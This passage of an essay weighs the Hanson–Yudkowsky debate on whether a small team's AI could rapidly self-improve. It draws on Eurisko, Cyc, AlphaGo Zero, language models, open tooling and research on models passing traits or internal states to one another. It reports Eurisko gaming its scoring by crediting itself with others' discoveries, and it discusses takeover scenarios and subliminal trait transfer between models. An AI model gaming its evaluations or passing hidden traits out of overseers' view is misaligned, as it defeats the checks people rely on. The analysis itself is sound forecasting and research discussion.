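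Other reference classes would change the tally. Hanson opened the debate with the example of Douglas Engelbart, who from the 1960s led a team that built computer tools in order to build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without taking over anything. Including it adds one more failure. Yudkowsky's preferred class contains two enormous successes, the origin of life and human intelligence, but no team of engineers produced either, so the class is weak evidence of what a team can do.

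In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes for catastrophes caused by superhuman AGI and conceded that such an AGI is in a real sense unprecedented. In the worked example, choosing a different reference class would mainly change the starting odds. Someone who starts by giving the small-team view a 10% chance, and takes p to be 5%, ends up at about 6% after ten failures, because the likelihood ratio is still 0.60 to 1.

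### If success would have left no survivors

If a small team had succeeded in 2005 and its AI had killed everyone, nobody would now be writing about the AGI projects of the 2000s. Anyone alive to count such successes will always find zero, so perhaps finding zero is no evidence that they were unlikely.

This objection comes from work on natural disasters. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, pointed out that observers will always find that their own species has survived, however common cosmic catastrophes are. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people who rely on the historical record therefore underestimate the frequency of disasters that kill all observers. The essay *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies the idea to failed predictions of doom.

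Thomas analyzes an example from Ćirković and his co-authors. In each period, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting, and life has only a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. The chance of an eruption that leaves survivors is therefore 5%, and the chance of no eruption is 50%, so only one in eleven periods that leave survivors contains an eruption. Survivors who trust their own history will apparently underestimate the eruption rate by a factor of 5.5.

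Thomas accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion because it doesn't account for life's survival over many periods. If eruptions really came every other period and were usually fatal, life would almost certainly have died out long ago. Its survival is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are rare. This cancels the correction, so the survivors should trust the observed frequency.

He supports this with a thought experiment about a Martian who studies the Earth's history and would have been alive whatever happened there. The Martian can estimate the rate of eruptions from their observed frequency in the ordinary way. A person on Earth knows the same facts about the eruptions, and differs only in knowing "I am the human" where the Martian knows "I am the Martian". That difference doesn't affect how often volcanoes erupt, so the two should reach the same estimate.

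The same reasoning applies to AGI projects. Suppose that each of ten projects has a 20% chance of success if the small-team view is true, and that any success would kill everyone on Earth. A Martian who gave the view even odds at first, and then saw the Earth still inhabited after ten attempts, would lower its probability to 10%. People on Earth have the same evidence and should do the same.

A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* reached Thomas's conclusion using an example with a coin and a tile. Someone flips a biased coin hundreds of times, and each time it lands heads, the tile may turn red. People who end up with a blue tile have, on average, seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would predict. Yet the frequency they saw is still their best estimate of that bias, because a blue tile is more likely when heads are rare. The essayist replied that a person can see a red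 tile but cannot observe their own extinction. The commenter agreed but could not see why this difference should change the answer. The Martian example supports the commenter, since a Martian could have seen a dead Earth and still ends up with the same estimate as the human.

Thomas expects disagreement about one step, how to reason when a chance event also determines how many observers there will be. But the small-team case does not depend on his argument alone, because the objection covers only successes that kill everyone. Goertzel and Voss were hoping for useful products, which people would have noticed, as they would have noticed near misses such as a system that improved itself for a few weeks and then stalled. The public record of the six projects contains no such system, and the objection cannot explain its absence, since a near miss would have left people alive to notice it.

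### Scoring the debate in 2023

Fifteen years after the blog debate, a pseudonymous blogger reviewed its roughly 700 pages to see whether Hanson's or Yudkowsky's predictions had held up better. To avoid cherry-picking, the blogger scored only claims from that collection on which later events had produced strong evidence. For each claim, the blogger asked whether those events would have surprised someone who believed Hanson more than someone who believed Yudkowsky.

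Hanson came out slightly ahead. The blogger warned that the sample was small and could see a case for anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson, depending on how the questions were weighted. Five questions seemed fairly straightforward. Others depended on how charitably one read the two men, and the blogger found it painful to extract clear predictions from so much text.

The surprise test is an informal likelihood ratio, so it works only if the scorer knows what each view predicted. Several commenters doubted that anyone did. One thought the scorecard credited Hanson with predictions he would not have made. Another suggested that if readers still argue about whether a prediction came true, it may have been more like astrology, which sounds right in hindsight, than a forecast that people can check. A third had reread the debate and thought Yudkowsky came off better, despite some major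 mistakes. A fourth thought it reasonable to put off judging most of the questions because the future both men were writing about had not fully arrived.

The score also counts two correlated questions separately. Two of the five clearer questions were whether AIs would be able to share what they know and whether developers would be able to share improvements between systems. Both depend largely on whether AI designs would become more alike. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* makes the general point with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A theory that did not predict GPT-4 should lose credit for that only once, and not again for every new technique for steering such models, because those techniques are not very surprising once the model exists. Treating the two sharing questions as one would shrink an already slight lead.

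## Whether accumulated content was what the projects lacked

Hanson's best evidence that AI needs content came from Eurisko, a self-modifying program by Douglas Lenat that both Hanson and Yudkowsky admired. When Eurisko stalled, Lenat concluded that it lacked content, and he spent the rest of his life trying to supply it.

### Eurisko and the lesson Lenat drew

Lenat's Automated Mathematician of 1976 started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules for finding interesting new ones. It reached the natural numbers and the primes, but then got stuck in elementary arithmetic. Lenat decided that each rule could produce only a limited number of discoveries, so he designed Eurisko to invent new rules as well. For example, it started with a rule to investigate extreme cases and developed one to investigate cases close to the extremes. According to Hanson and Yudkowsky, most of the conceptual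 work was finding a way to write rules that could modify themselves without constantly breaking.

In 1981 Lenat entered Eurisko in a tournament of Traveller, a game of space warfare in which players design fleets on a fixed budget. Most players brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armored and fitted with many small weapons, and it won. The organizers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win, because every morning he had thrown out the bad rules Eurisko had generated overnight. One of those rules had received a nearly perfect score by listing itself as a co-discoverer of other rules' best ideas.

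Then the improvements stopped. Eurisko's rules for inventing rules also stopped being useful, after a dozen or so uses each. Lenat thought people avoid this because they know an enormous amount about ordinary life and can use what they know about one part of it to make progress in another. For example, a doctor who knows something about war can think of surrounding an infection with antibiotics.

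Hanson endorsed this lesson in his December 2008 post "I Heart Cyc". He thought that anyone who rated Eurisko as highly as Yudkowsky did should take the conclusion of its designer, Lenat, seriously. If Lenat was right, AIs learned slowly mainly because they had so little knowledge to build on, and people would have to supply that knowledge until a system could ask questions, read and learn for itself. Hanson added that a foom driven by a better architecture is less plausible if architecture is overrated.

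The argument depends on Lenat's diagnosis, which Yudkowsky rejected. Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko changed itself either blindly or by simple rules, and that it lacked "insight", meaning abstract knowledge that tells a searcher where to look. Insight in this sense is also something a system knows, so the two explanations differ less than they seem to. Eurisko's stall is consistent with both Lenat's view that it needed millions of ordinary facts and Yudkowsky's view that it needed a few very powerful ones.

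### Replacing the names with symbols

Lenat tested his own explanation by starting Cyc in 1984, a project to write down common sense by hand in a formal language that a computer could reason with. He began with two sentences that he wanted Cyc to understand: "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." To make sense of them, a reader has to know that death is permanent, that the two men fought a war, and that a general may still mourn his enemy. Encyclopedias leave such things out because everyone knows them. Lenat compared the work to priming a pump. He expected that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, Cyc would be able to learn more by reading, without their help.

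Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote in 1993 that content was the bottleneck in AI and that sooner or later "someone has to bite the Content bullet". Yudkowsky, who thought Lenat was wasting his life, proposed testing any supposed AI by replacing all the English names in it with random symbols and seeing what it can still do.

Cyc stores the fact that Bob is an engineer as a link between three symbols, roughly Bob, works-as and engineer. If arbitrary labels replaced these names, the entry might read G1, G2, G3. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would play exactly as well after such a replacement, because its play doesn't depend on the word "knight". Yudkowsky granted that Cyc might still be able to count and to check some simple sets of axioms for consistency, but he called the rest of its knowledge "bogus".

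If the names in Cyc were replaced with meaningless symbols, it would draw the same conclusions as before, but nobody could tell what they were about. This test is useful because it separates what a program does from what its readers supply. The Automated Mathematician, for instance, did not name the prime numbers itself. Lenat recognized them among its concepts and typed in the name.

Hanson answered that conversation is a kind of action, and that a person would fail the test too, because someone whose every word was replaced with a random one could no longer talk to other people.

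A large network of facts can also partly pin down what its symbols mean. "G1 is on G2" could describe a cat on a mat or a dog on a sofa. If other entries describe the shape of G1's pupils, and others explain what pupils and eyes are, fewer things fit the symbol. With enough entries, perhaps only cats would. But Cyc could not look at a cat to check, so the test still counts against a system made only of hand-written symbols, though it is much weaker against one that learns how words are used.

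Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, though a trainer could teach it to hold up the right signs in the right order. Since a chimpanzee's mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc, he saw no reason to think that Cyc understood the sentence. Hanson replied that computers already did many things that chimpanzees cannot, and that nobody knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was the best weak ability to develop first.

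### Forty years of Cyc

*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) describes the project's progress after eleven years. Lenat's team had spent a person-century writing about a million commonsense axioms, which covered roughly 100,000 concepts. Cyc had inferred and stored millions more axioms. The axioms needed a lot of care because most everyday truths have exceptions. Some are false during heart surgery, for example, so each one has to be tied to the contexts in which it holds. Lenat had very high hopes that Cyc would learn for itself and understand ordinary language within ten years.

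Cyc did neither on anything like the scale Lenat had in mind. *Cyc*, Liu's obituary for the project, puts the totals after forty years at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, or about $7 and eight minutes of work per rule. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that a company called Lucid was selling Cyc's abilities commercially and working with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies, using requests that doctors could type in plain English. Cyc's known commercial uses resemble what ordinary database and expert-system companies sell.

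At Jane Street in 2011, Yudkowsky said that Cyc was supposed to take off once people had put in lots of knowledge, and that it "totally didn't". Hanson, who still found the system impressive, answered that nobody had ever known how much knowledge was required, so Cyc apparently did not have enough. In a post a few days later, he conceded that Lenat might instead have collected the wrong content or put it in the wrong format.

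Hanson's first answer is hard to test, because whenever Cyc fails someone can say that it needs more content. But around 1991 Lenat expected Cyc to start learning more easily by reading than by hand entry once it held about 10 million facts, which he hoped would happen in 1994 or 1995. It eventually held three times as many. The team rewrote Cyc's language around 1990, so a rule in the later system may not equal a fact in the earlier one. Even so, if content was what Cyc lacked, it would have to need far more than Lenat thought.

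Hanson also predicted in 2008 that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats. Few researchers outside Lenat's company ever used that knowledge, and the open version, OpenCyc, shut down. The blogger who scored the debate in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) sided with Yudkowsky on this question for much the same reason. Some researchers still want such a resource. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), which more than thirty of them signed, describes the goal behind Cyc as one that persists in AI.

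Cyc's failure makes it harder to use the record of the 2000s as evidence that the projects lacked content. Webmind, Adaptive A.I. and the others failed with little hand-entered knowledge, but Cyc failed too, with far more than any of them. If content alone had been missing, Cyc should at least have got much further than the others, but it never learned faster than its staff could enter knowledge by hand. The comparison is imperfect because Cyc also had a different design from the AGI projects and was never built to act in the world. Still, anyone who cites the small teams' failures as support for Hanson has to explain Cyc's as well, and the natural explanation is that its content was of the wrong kind.

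### Where content can come from

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky said Hanson had to show not only that minds need content, but also that there is "no master trick to learning or producing content". Yudkowsky saw such tricks throughout history. Chemistry and biology both grew out of the experimental method, and farmers who had the idea of growing plants went on to learn how to grow many different ones. Hanson answered that most innovation consists of many small gains, like the long series of minor improvements that made locomotives faster and more efficient.

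Whether there is a master trick depends on where the content comes from.

| Kind of content | How the system gets it | Main limit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered by hand | People write facts and rules in a formal language | Staff time | Cyc |
| Learned from human data | A learning method finds patterns in text, images or records that people made | The supply of data, and the compute to process it | Language models |
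| Generated by practice | The system makes attempts, and a program or person scores them | A reliable way to score them | AlphaGo Zero |

If AI needs content entered by hand, the small-team scenario fails, because a small team cannot enter the contents of civilization. If a general method can learn from human data, the team can use what billions of people have already written. A system that learns from its own practice may need even less from outsiders. Hanson's argument against the small team is strong for hand-entered content and weakens as the system learns more of its content from data or practice.

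A program may be unable to use content that already exists. By 2008, for example, people had written hundreds of books of problems for the board game Go. A determined beginner could become a strong amateur by working through them, but no program could learn to play by reading them.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without records of human games. DeepMind gave it the rules and the positions of the stones. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had started from records of games by strong players and used separate neural networks to suggest moves and to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used one network for both.

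AlphaGo Zero's network starts with random settings, so at first it plays nonsense. Before each move, a search program looks ahead along the lines of play that the network rates as promising, and it usually picks a better move than the network's initial choice. AlphaGo Zero plays whole games against itself this way. Training then adjusts the network to bring its initial choices closer to the moves the search picked, and its predictions of the winner closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the next round of search stronger, which provides better moves to learn from.

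After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, noted that it ran on just four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. The finished program used those four chips to play, but DeepMind needed many more to generate millions of games in three days, which put the training beyond the means of a basement project.

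Yudkowsky counted the result as evidence for his side. DeepMind's program got better after the company threw away centuries of human Go knowledge, the sort of thing that was supposed to keep a newcomer from racing ahead. He also stressed that within about two years, and without redesigning themselves, programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that human opponents no longer mattered. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such a quick rise.

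Yudkowsky also anticipated the objection that an AI will always have to gather facts about the real world slowly, however fast it thinks. Go is a closed world in which a program can learn everything by playing, whereas most of what people know about the real world came from experience. He replied that people learn such facts from one another, and that humans need centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. He wanted anyone who assumed that an AI must gather these facts slowly to write that assumption down, because he thought the world would end if it was false.

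Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, and that computer science already had plenty of those. Programs that sort lists or fit lines to data are also simple and also beat people at narrow tasks in many fields. In his experience, most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, and managing the complexity is the hard part. He had never claimed that researchers had found all the simple tools, so finding another was little evidence against his view. He thought the complexity of the most capable broad systems would be better evidence. The human brain was arguably one such system, and people could also examine artificial ones when they arrived.

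AlphaGo Zero refutes the strong claim about content that a machine must inherit human knowledge to surpass people in a field they have studied for centuries. But Hanson was right that Go is narrow. It has exact rules that a computer can simulate quickly, and every game ends with a definite winner. A program that practices medicine or runs a business gets its results slowly, and people may disagree about whether it did well.

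In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that examples of a big, lumpy innovation greatly improving a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. The next candidate for such an example was a system much broader than a Go program.

### Language models and the human inheritance

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), mostly from web pages and books. Nobody wrote down the facts it was supposed to learn. It could translate, answer questions and write short programs after seeing a few examples of each task. Commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote that much the same points applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3 as to AlphaGo Zero. The two GPT models used the transformer, an off-the-shelf neural network design, with a great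 deal of compute, and beat all sorts of more specialized methods.

A language model begins training with each token represented by an arbitrary number, just as Yudkowsky's test would leave Cyc with arbitrary symbols. Renumbering the tokens before training would make no difference, because the model learns what they mean from how people use them. Many models also learn from images, so they can connect the word "cat" with pictures of cats. Cyc's staff tried to give their symbols meaning one rule at a time, while a language model learns much of a word's meaning from the enormous number of sentences in which the word appears.

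Hanson's 2008 position has held up only in part. Language models inherit what people already know, as he thought a new AI would have to. They would be useless without their training text, and developers work hard to find more of it and remove the worst. Hanson also wrote that future superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from vast content and computing power, with new architecture adding little.

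But in 2008 he also wrote that creating human-level intelligence by "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is ...". That claim now looks wrong, because a general learning method, applied to text that nobody had structured for a machine, produced systems far more capable than Cyc across a very wide range of tasks.

Hanson might reply that web text is hardly raw data, because people have already sorted the world into concepts, worked out what matters and written down the results. He made a similar point when he and Yudkowsky argued about human babies. He said that a baby does get raw data, but that its genes lead it to expect certain kinds of patterns, and its parents direct its attention and tell it things. Developers also train their models on answers that people have written or rated. The reply is fair, and his argument about content still stands, but the reply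 does not justify his expectation that people would have to translate that content for machines by hand.

Yudkowsky had expected the learning method to matter and the internet to make content easy to collect. That was close to what happened, except that he imagined an AI with a powerful design that was already good at thinking before it read everything. Language models are poor at almost everything until they have read a great deal, and they improve gradually as they read. Lenat was therefore right that a system's ability to learn new things grows with what it already knows, but wrong that people had to supply the first few million facts before it could start reading.

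Yudkowsky did not treat these models as a simple victory. In a written conversation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether GPT-3 counted against his views. Yudkowsky called it some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have more or less predicted it. He was still not convinced that a much larger version, trained on far more text, would match people. Later he wrote that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's side than his own position in the debate. He was surprised by how little architectural complexity a general system needed and how quickly such systems improved with more compute.

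Hanson and Yudkowsky can therefore both cite language models as support, because their original question did not separate how much content a system needs from how it acquires that content. The models need an enormous amount of content, as Hanson thought, and a fairly simple general method can absorb it, as Yudkowsky thought. The method matters more for the small-team scenario. Once it exists, a team no longer needs thousands of people to enter knowledge, although it still needs the computers to process the text.

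The web already held more text than any of the teams of the 2000s could have used, and Wikipedia opened in 2001. The teams lacked a way to get that text into their systems. The size of Cyc does not show whether better ideas or faster computers would have provided one.

### Problems that models set themselves

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. If progress depended on that text alone, it would slow down, and the owners of private data would have an advantage. Developers have responded by training models on their own output.

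Training a model only on its own writing does not work well. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text from the one before, and found that they got steadily worse. Rare words and unusual facts disappeared first, and later models produced nonsense. Other researchers found that keeping the original human data in the training set largely prevented this. AlphaGo Zero avoided the problem because the rules of Go determined who won each game, so every round of practice gave the network new information.

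Mathematics and programming offer something similar, since a computer can often check an answer. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason by trial and error. DeepSeek started with a model already trained on text, gave it a large set of problems, and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers, without showing it worked solutions. Its score on the 2024 edition of a difficult American high-school mathematics contest rose from about 16% to 71%. The model found the reasoning steps itself, but people still supplied the problems.

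Absolute Zero, which researchers in China and the United States released later in 2025, also removed the need for problems written by people. The model invents small programming puzzles. For example, it might give a program and an input and ask for the output, or give a program and an output and ask for an input that would produce it. It then tries to solve the puzzles, and a Python interpreter runs the code to check its answers. The model gets no reward for inventing a puzzle that it always or never solves, so training favors puzzles at the edge of its ability. On average across coding and mathematics tests, it beat comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had selected.

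Despite its name, Absolute Zero started with Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba had trained on huge amounts of human text and code. This raises the question of whether practice adds new ability or only makes a model more reliable at what it had already learned from people.

In 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University compared models trained by trial and error with the original models they were built from. The trained models did better when each model had a single attempt at a problem, but the original models solved at least as many problems when given hundreds of attempts. This suggests that the training had mostly taught the models to find good answers in fewer attempts. A team at Nvidia then trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that its original model had failed in every attempt. The two results are compatible if short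 training mainly sharpens existing skills and longer training can add new ones.

In 2026, developers still train the leading public language models on human text first, then train them extensively on problems with checkable answers. The gains still depend on human data, but less directly than in 2020, because people supply the starting knowledge and often the problems, while the models produce more and more of the worked solutions. Nobody has trained a broadly capable language model without human text, so it is hard to say how much of the later improvement would have happened without it.

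The assumption that Yudkowsky asked people to write down in 2017 now matters more than Cyc does. A Python interpreter can check a program in a fraction of a second, but a new drug takes years to test, and a change in company policy may take just as long to evaluate. If most of the remaining content is that slow to test, faster thinking will help an AI choose better experiments, but it will still have to wait for the results. A small team whose system learns mainly from quickly checkable problems could produce a great deal of content without outside contributors, but it would still need laboratories, customers or other people's data for the rest.

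## Whether many contributors beat an isolated team

Even if a small team's AI could acquire content on its own, Hanson still doubted that it would improve faster than the rest of the world, because the team would have to make its improvements alone while everyone outside could pool theirs.

### UberTool and Engelbart

UberTool, the imaginary company that keeps its self-improving tools to itself, is the small-team scenario written as a business plan. In Hanson's terms, one type of tool aids another if people use the first to improve the second. For example, a better compiler helps programmers write a better text editor, which helps them improve the compiler. When such loops are short and strong, a whole set of tools can improve very quickly, which Hanson called a "mutual improvement storm".

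Hanson warned that these storms usually run out quickly. By his count, at most three in history were large and long enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate. Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need something on the scale of the invention of human brains. He added that he would distrust a company with such a plan if it talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in it would not talk that way.

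Hanson's real-world example was Engelbart's team, which grew out of a proposal Engelbart published in 1962. Nielsen (2015) quotes Engelbart's description of the goal, which excluded "isolated clever tricks that help in particular situations". Engelbart wanted a whole way of working that combined human hunches and trial and error with better concepts, notation, methods and machines.

Hanson could hardly imagine better conditions for a takeoff than Engelbart's. Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of his century soon after it appeared, and he foresaw in detail what people would do with it. Yet his team did not become unusually productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that the team had missed some key insight. He thought it would have made little difference if Engelbart had traveled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software.

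Hanson argued that the team lacked the "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of people who build and use tools. Someone who works in a text editor all day discovers that one command is slow and another loses footnotes, and then fixes the fault or complains to somebody who can. A million users find far more of these faults than twenty people do, and each repair helps all of them.

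Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to this at Jane Street, where Hanson argued that a programming language with many users improves faster because more people can help improve it. Yudkowsky said he suspected that the firm hosting them used a proprietary language, and a man in the audience answered that it was esoteric, not proprietary. Hanson replied that a firm with an unusual language can tailor it to its own needs but has fewer people to help improve it.

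A team with a key insight would still face this problem. Hanson said in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts that big ideas usually need many small, matching ones before they work.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed if he had tried to be UberTool, but blamed the tools, which sped up the easy part of the work. Engelbart wrote with delight about cutting and pasting text, a real advance on the typewriter. But if he overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the effort of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, a tool that he expected to raise a writer's output by 20% would raise it by 2%. The hard part is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which happens in the brain, and no software could rewrite the brain.

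Engelbart's loop was too weak to sustain itself. Yudkowsky imagined a team whose tools make it 50% more productive, which leads to a further gain of 10% and then one of 1%. The team ends up with 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01, or about 1.67 times its original output, which will not beat an outside world with a thousand times as many people.

A small team also gets most of its progress from outside. Engelbart could improve his software, but he had to buy chips and electricity from other companies. If a team creates 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky concluded that a local explosion is possible only if most of the work that drives it happens inside the project. He called it "a different story" if the UberTool was itself a mind and could take over more and more of the outside work.

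In the discussion of *Recursion Magic*, Yudkowsky's essay setting out his idea of recursion, Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computer tools made an office worker only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. He also asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive, when many earlier inventions had opened up new things for people to improve. Yudkowsky answered that even a 50% gain should not impress anyone unless it led to tools that brought further gains.

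Engelbart's failure cannot settle whether many contributors beat an isolated team, because Hanson's and Yudkowsky's theories both predict it. But Yudkowsky concedes in his reply that until an AI can do most of the research on itself, its makers, like Engelbart, depend on the outside world for nearly all their progress. Every AGI project of the 2000s was in that position. Hanson's argument therefore applies to the long period before a team has a self-improving AI, and Yudkowsky's reply applies only afterward. AI agents that did the work of outside contributors could shorten that period.

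### What the AGI projects seemed to show

Hanson and Yudkowsky both used the AGI projects of the time as evidence, but drew opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky pointed out in December 2008 that nobody could buy a standard database of knowledge and plug it into a new AI. Chess programs could share records of games, but not what they had learned from those games. Researchers writing a new program found it easier to give it examples and let it learn everything from scratch.

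He expected even two copies of the same program to have trouble sharing ideas. If each saw an apple for the first time, formed its own concept of it and built further ideas on that concept, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Programs with different architectures would find sharing much harder, and the same barriers would keep them from trading improvements to their code. At Jane Street he compared AI projects to species, whose members share genes only with each other.

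Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions. Programmers might design a family of AIs to share what they learned, and a few general algorithms might be worth selling to anyone. But an AI that could understand another system's algorithm and install it in itself could already do AI research, and he expected the takeoff to have started by then.

Hanson thought the variety of approaches Yudkowsky saw at AGI conferences was normal for a young technology. Inventors once built steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. When people start using real products, they learn what works, and popular designs become hard to displace because so many others use them. Visionaries choose incompatible approaches, but companies with customers try much harder to match standards. He wrote that "those who stick with odd standards tend to be marginalized", and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups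 that share their improvements.

He had also listed conditions that shrink a winner's lead in any industry, including leaks of information, shared standards, and competitors' need for one another's products. Farming and industry gave their first adopters a smaller advantage than earlier transitions had, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

The AGI projects were weak evidence for either view. They had few customers, so nobody was pressing them to be compatible, and their differences gave little indication of what an AI industry would look like. Yudkowsky told Hanson that anyone who expected things to change had to make the case for it. Hanson based his case on the history of other technologies. Both views can now be checked against an actual AI industry.

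### The field converges

Hanson was right about standards. Most AI researchers now use neural networks, and most of the best-known systems use one design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. OpenAI released its first GPT model, built on that design, a year later. One of Google's most valuable inventions thus helped create its main rival, so the early history of language models fits poorly with the idea that gains stay with the team that makes them.

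Large companies also gave away their tools. Google released TensorFlow, a library of code for building neural networks, in 2015, and Facebook released PyTorch soon afterwards. Thousands of programmers have contributed to each. Small improvements spread through these libraries much as Hanson described. In 2022, for example, researchers at Stanford published FlashAttention, a way to run the transformer's central calculation faster and with less memory. Within a year PyTorch included it, so anyone could use it without knowing how it worked.

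Some developers go further and release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, study it or train it further for a new task. A hospital can adapt such a model to medical records for a tiny fraction of the millions of dollars it cost to train.

The blogger who scored the debate in 2023 gave Hanson the point on sharing improvements between systems, which seems right. But the industry differs somewhat from his prediction that developers would build up a common stock of content piece by piece. Large laboratories share methods, software and some data, yet they often train a new leading model from scratch and discard the old one. One reader of the scorecard found this so wasteful that he counted it in Yudkowsky's favor.

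Sharing also makes it easier for small teams to build a capable AI. A team in a basement can now start with a tested architecture, free software and a trained model. None of the AGI projects of the 2000s had anything like this. But all of the team's rivals have the same resources, which makes it harder for the team to get far ahead.

### Can separate networks trade what they know?

Yudkowsky's claim about the apple has held up better than his claim about code. Two networks with the same architecture can store knowledge differently, because each starts with random weights and learns its own internal representations. Developers can sometimes combine two networks by averaging their weights, but this generally works only if both were developed from the same partly trained model. In the discussion of the 2023 scorecard, one reader argued that this requirement rules out exchange between the vast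 majority of large language models. Another replied that there were other ways to do it.

The most common one is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs. The student only has to imitate those outputs, so the two models can have completely different internal codes. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of its R1 model, to improve the reasoning of smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. But in 2023, researchers at Berkeley found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style much better than its knowledge.

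A student can also forget things it knew before. *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* describes a way to reduce this problem by dividing the training data, so that the student learns from the teacher on some examples and keeps its own behavior on others. The method transferred knowledge between nearly all the pairs of trained models the researchers tried, and even a weaker model could teach a stronger one something.

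A teacher model can pass on traits that nobody intended to transfer. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers give a teacher model a preference for an animal, have it generate data, and remove every explicit reference to the animal. A student model trained on the data may still pick up the preference. Early results suggested that this worked only if the two models had the same starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that when OLMo and Qwen models were trained on each other's lists of numbers, preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer in either direction.

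But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that a preference for an animal transferred between models with different starting weights, training text, sizes and architectures, though sometimes in only one direction. Such a preference is not useful knowledge, but these results suggest that separately trained networks have more in common than Yudkowsky's apple example implies.

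Other researchers have tried to connect models without using text. When a language model reads, it stores numbers for each token, called keys and values, and uses them as it writes. Copies of one model can use each other's stored numbers directly, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains, while different models generally need a translator. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) pairs two related Qwen models of different sizes whose stored numbers happen to have the same layout, so the researchers could try inserting one model's numbers into the other without a translator.

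*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) introduced a trained translator between mismatched models. With it, average accuracy was 6.4 to 14.2% higher than the models achieved alone, and about 3 to 5% higher than when they exchanged text. This looked like strong evidence that networks could share their internal representations.

*Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the receiving model was using those thoughts by replacing each message with one the sending model had produced for an unrelated question. If the content mattered, accuracy should have dropped sharply. Across five combinations of method and test, including *Cache-to-Cache*, accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points, even where the whole system had gained more than 15. Nearly all of the improvement came from training the connection, which in effect gave the receiver extra trained components.

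Wu and colleagues then built a connection that does depend on the message. The sending model drafts an answer, and a small translator passes on the numbers that model stored while drafting. On a test of general knowledge, a tiny Qwen model scored 37% by itself, 78% with messages from a model sixteen times its size, and 36% with messages meant for other questions. Much of that gain may come from the small model copying the large one's answer. A fairer comparison is with sending the same draft as text, which the direct connection beat by about six points on average.

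The technique also works between model families. In *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each of two models half the evidence needed to answer a question. Using Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, they got an average score of 52.4 with their translator and 48.9 with text, and the translator was almost seven times as fast.

These systems pass messages without changing the receiver's weights, so the receiver learns nothing lasting from the exchange. They can also be hard to scale because, as *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) points out, some methods need a separate translator for each sender-receiver pair. Ten models that all send and receive would need 90 translators. With a shared format they would need only 20, one into the format and one out of it for each model.

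In practice, as Liu and colleagues note, deployed systems nearly always communicate in ordinary language. Yudkowsky had thought it would take an immense amount of work to set up a language in which two AGI designs could exchange facts about the world. Developers never had to do that work, because language models learned a common language from people. Ordinary language is slower than exchanging internal codes directly and loses some detail, but it is good enough for one AI to explain a result to another or write thousands of lessons for it. Yudkowsky was therefore right that different AIs cannot trade what they know through their internal codes, but wrong that this would stop them from trading it in practice.

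### Why openness did not rescue OpenCog

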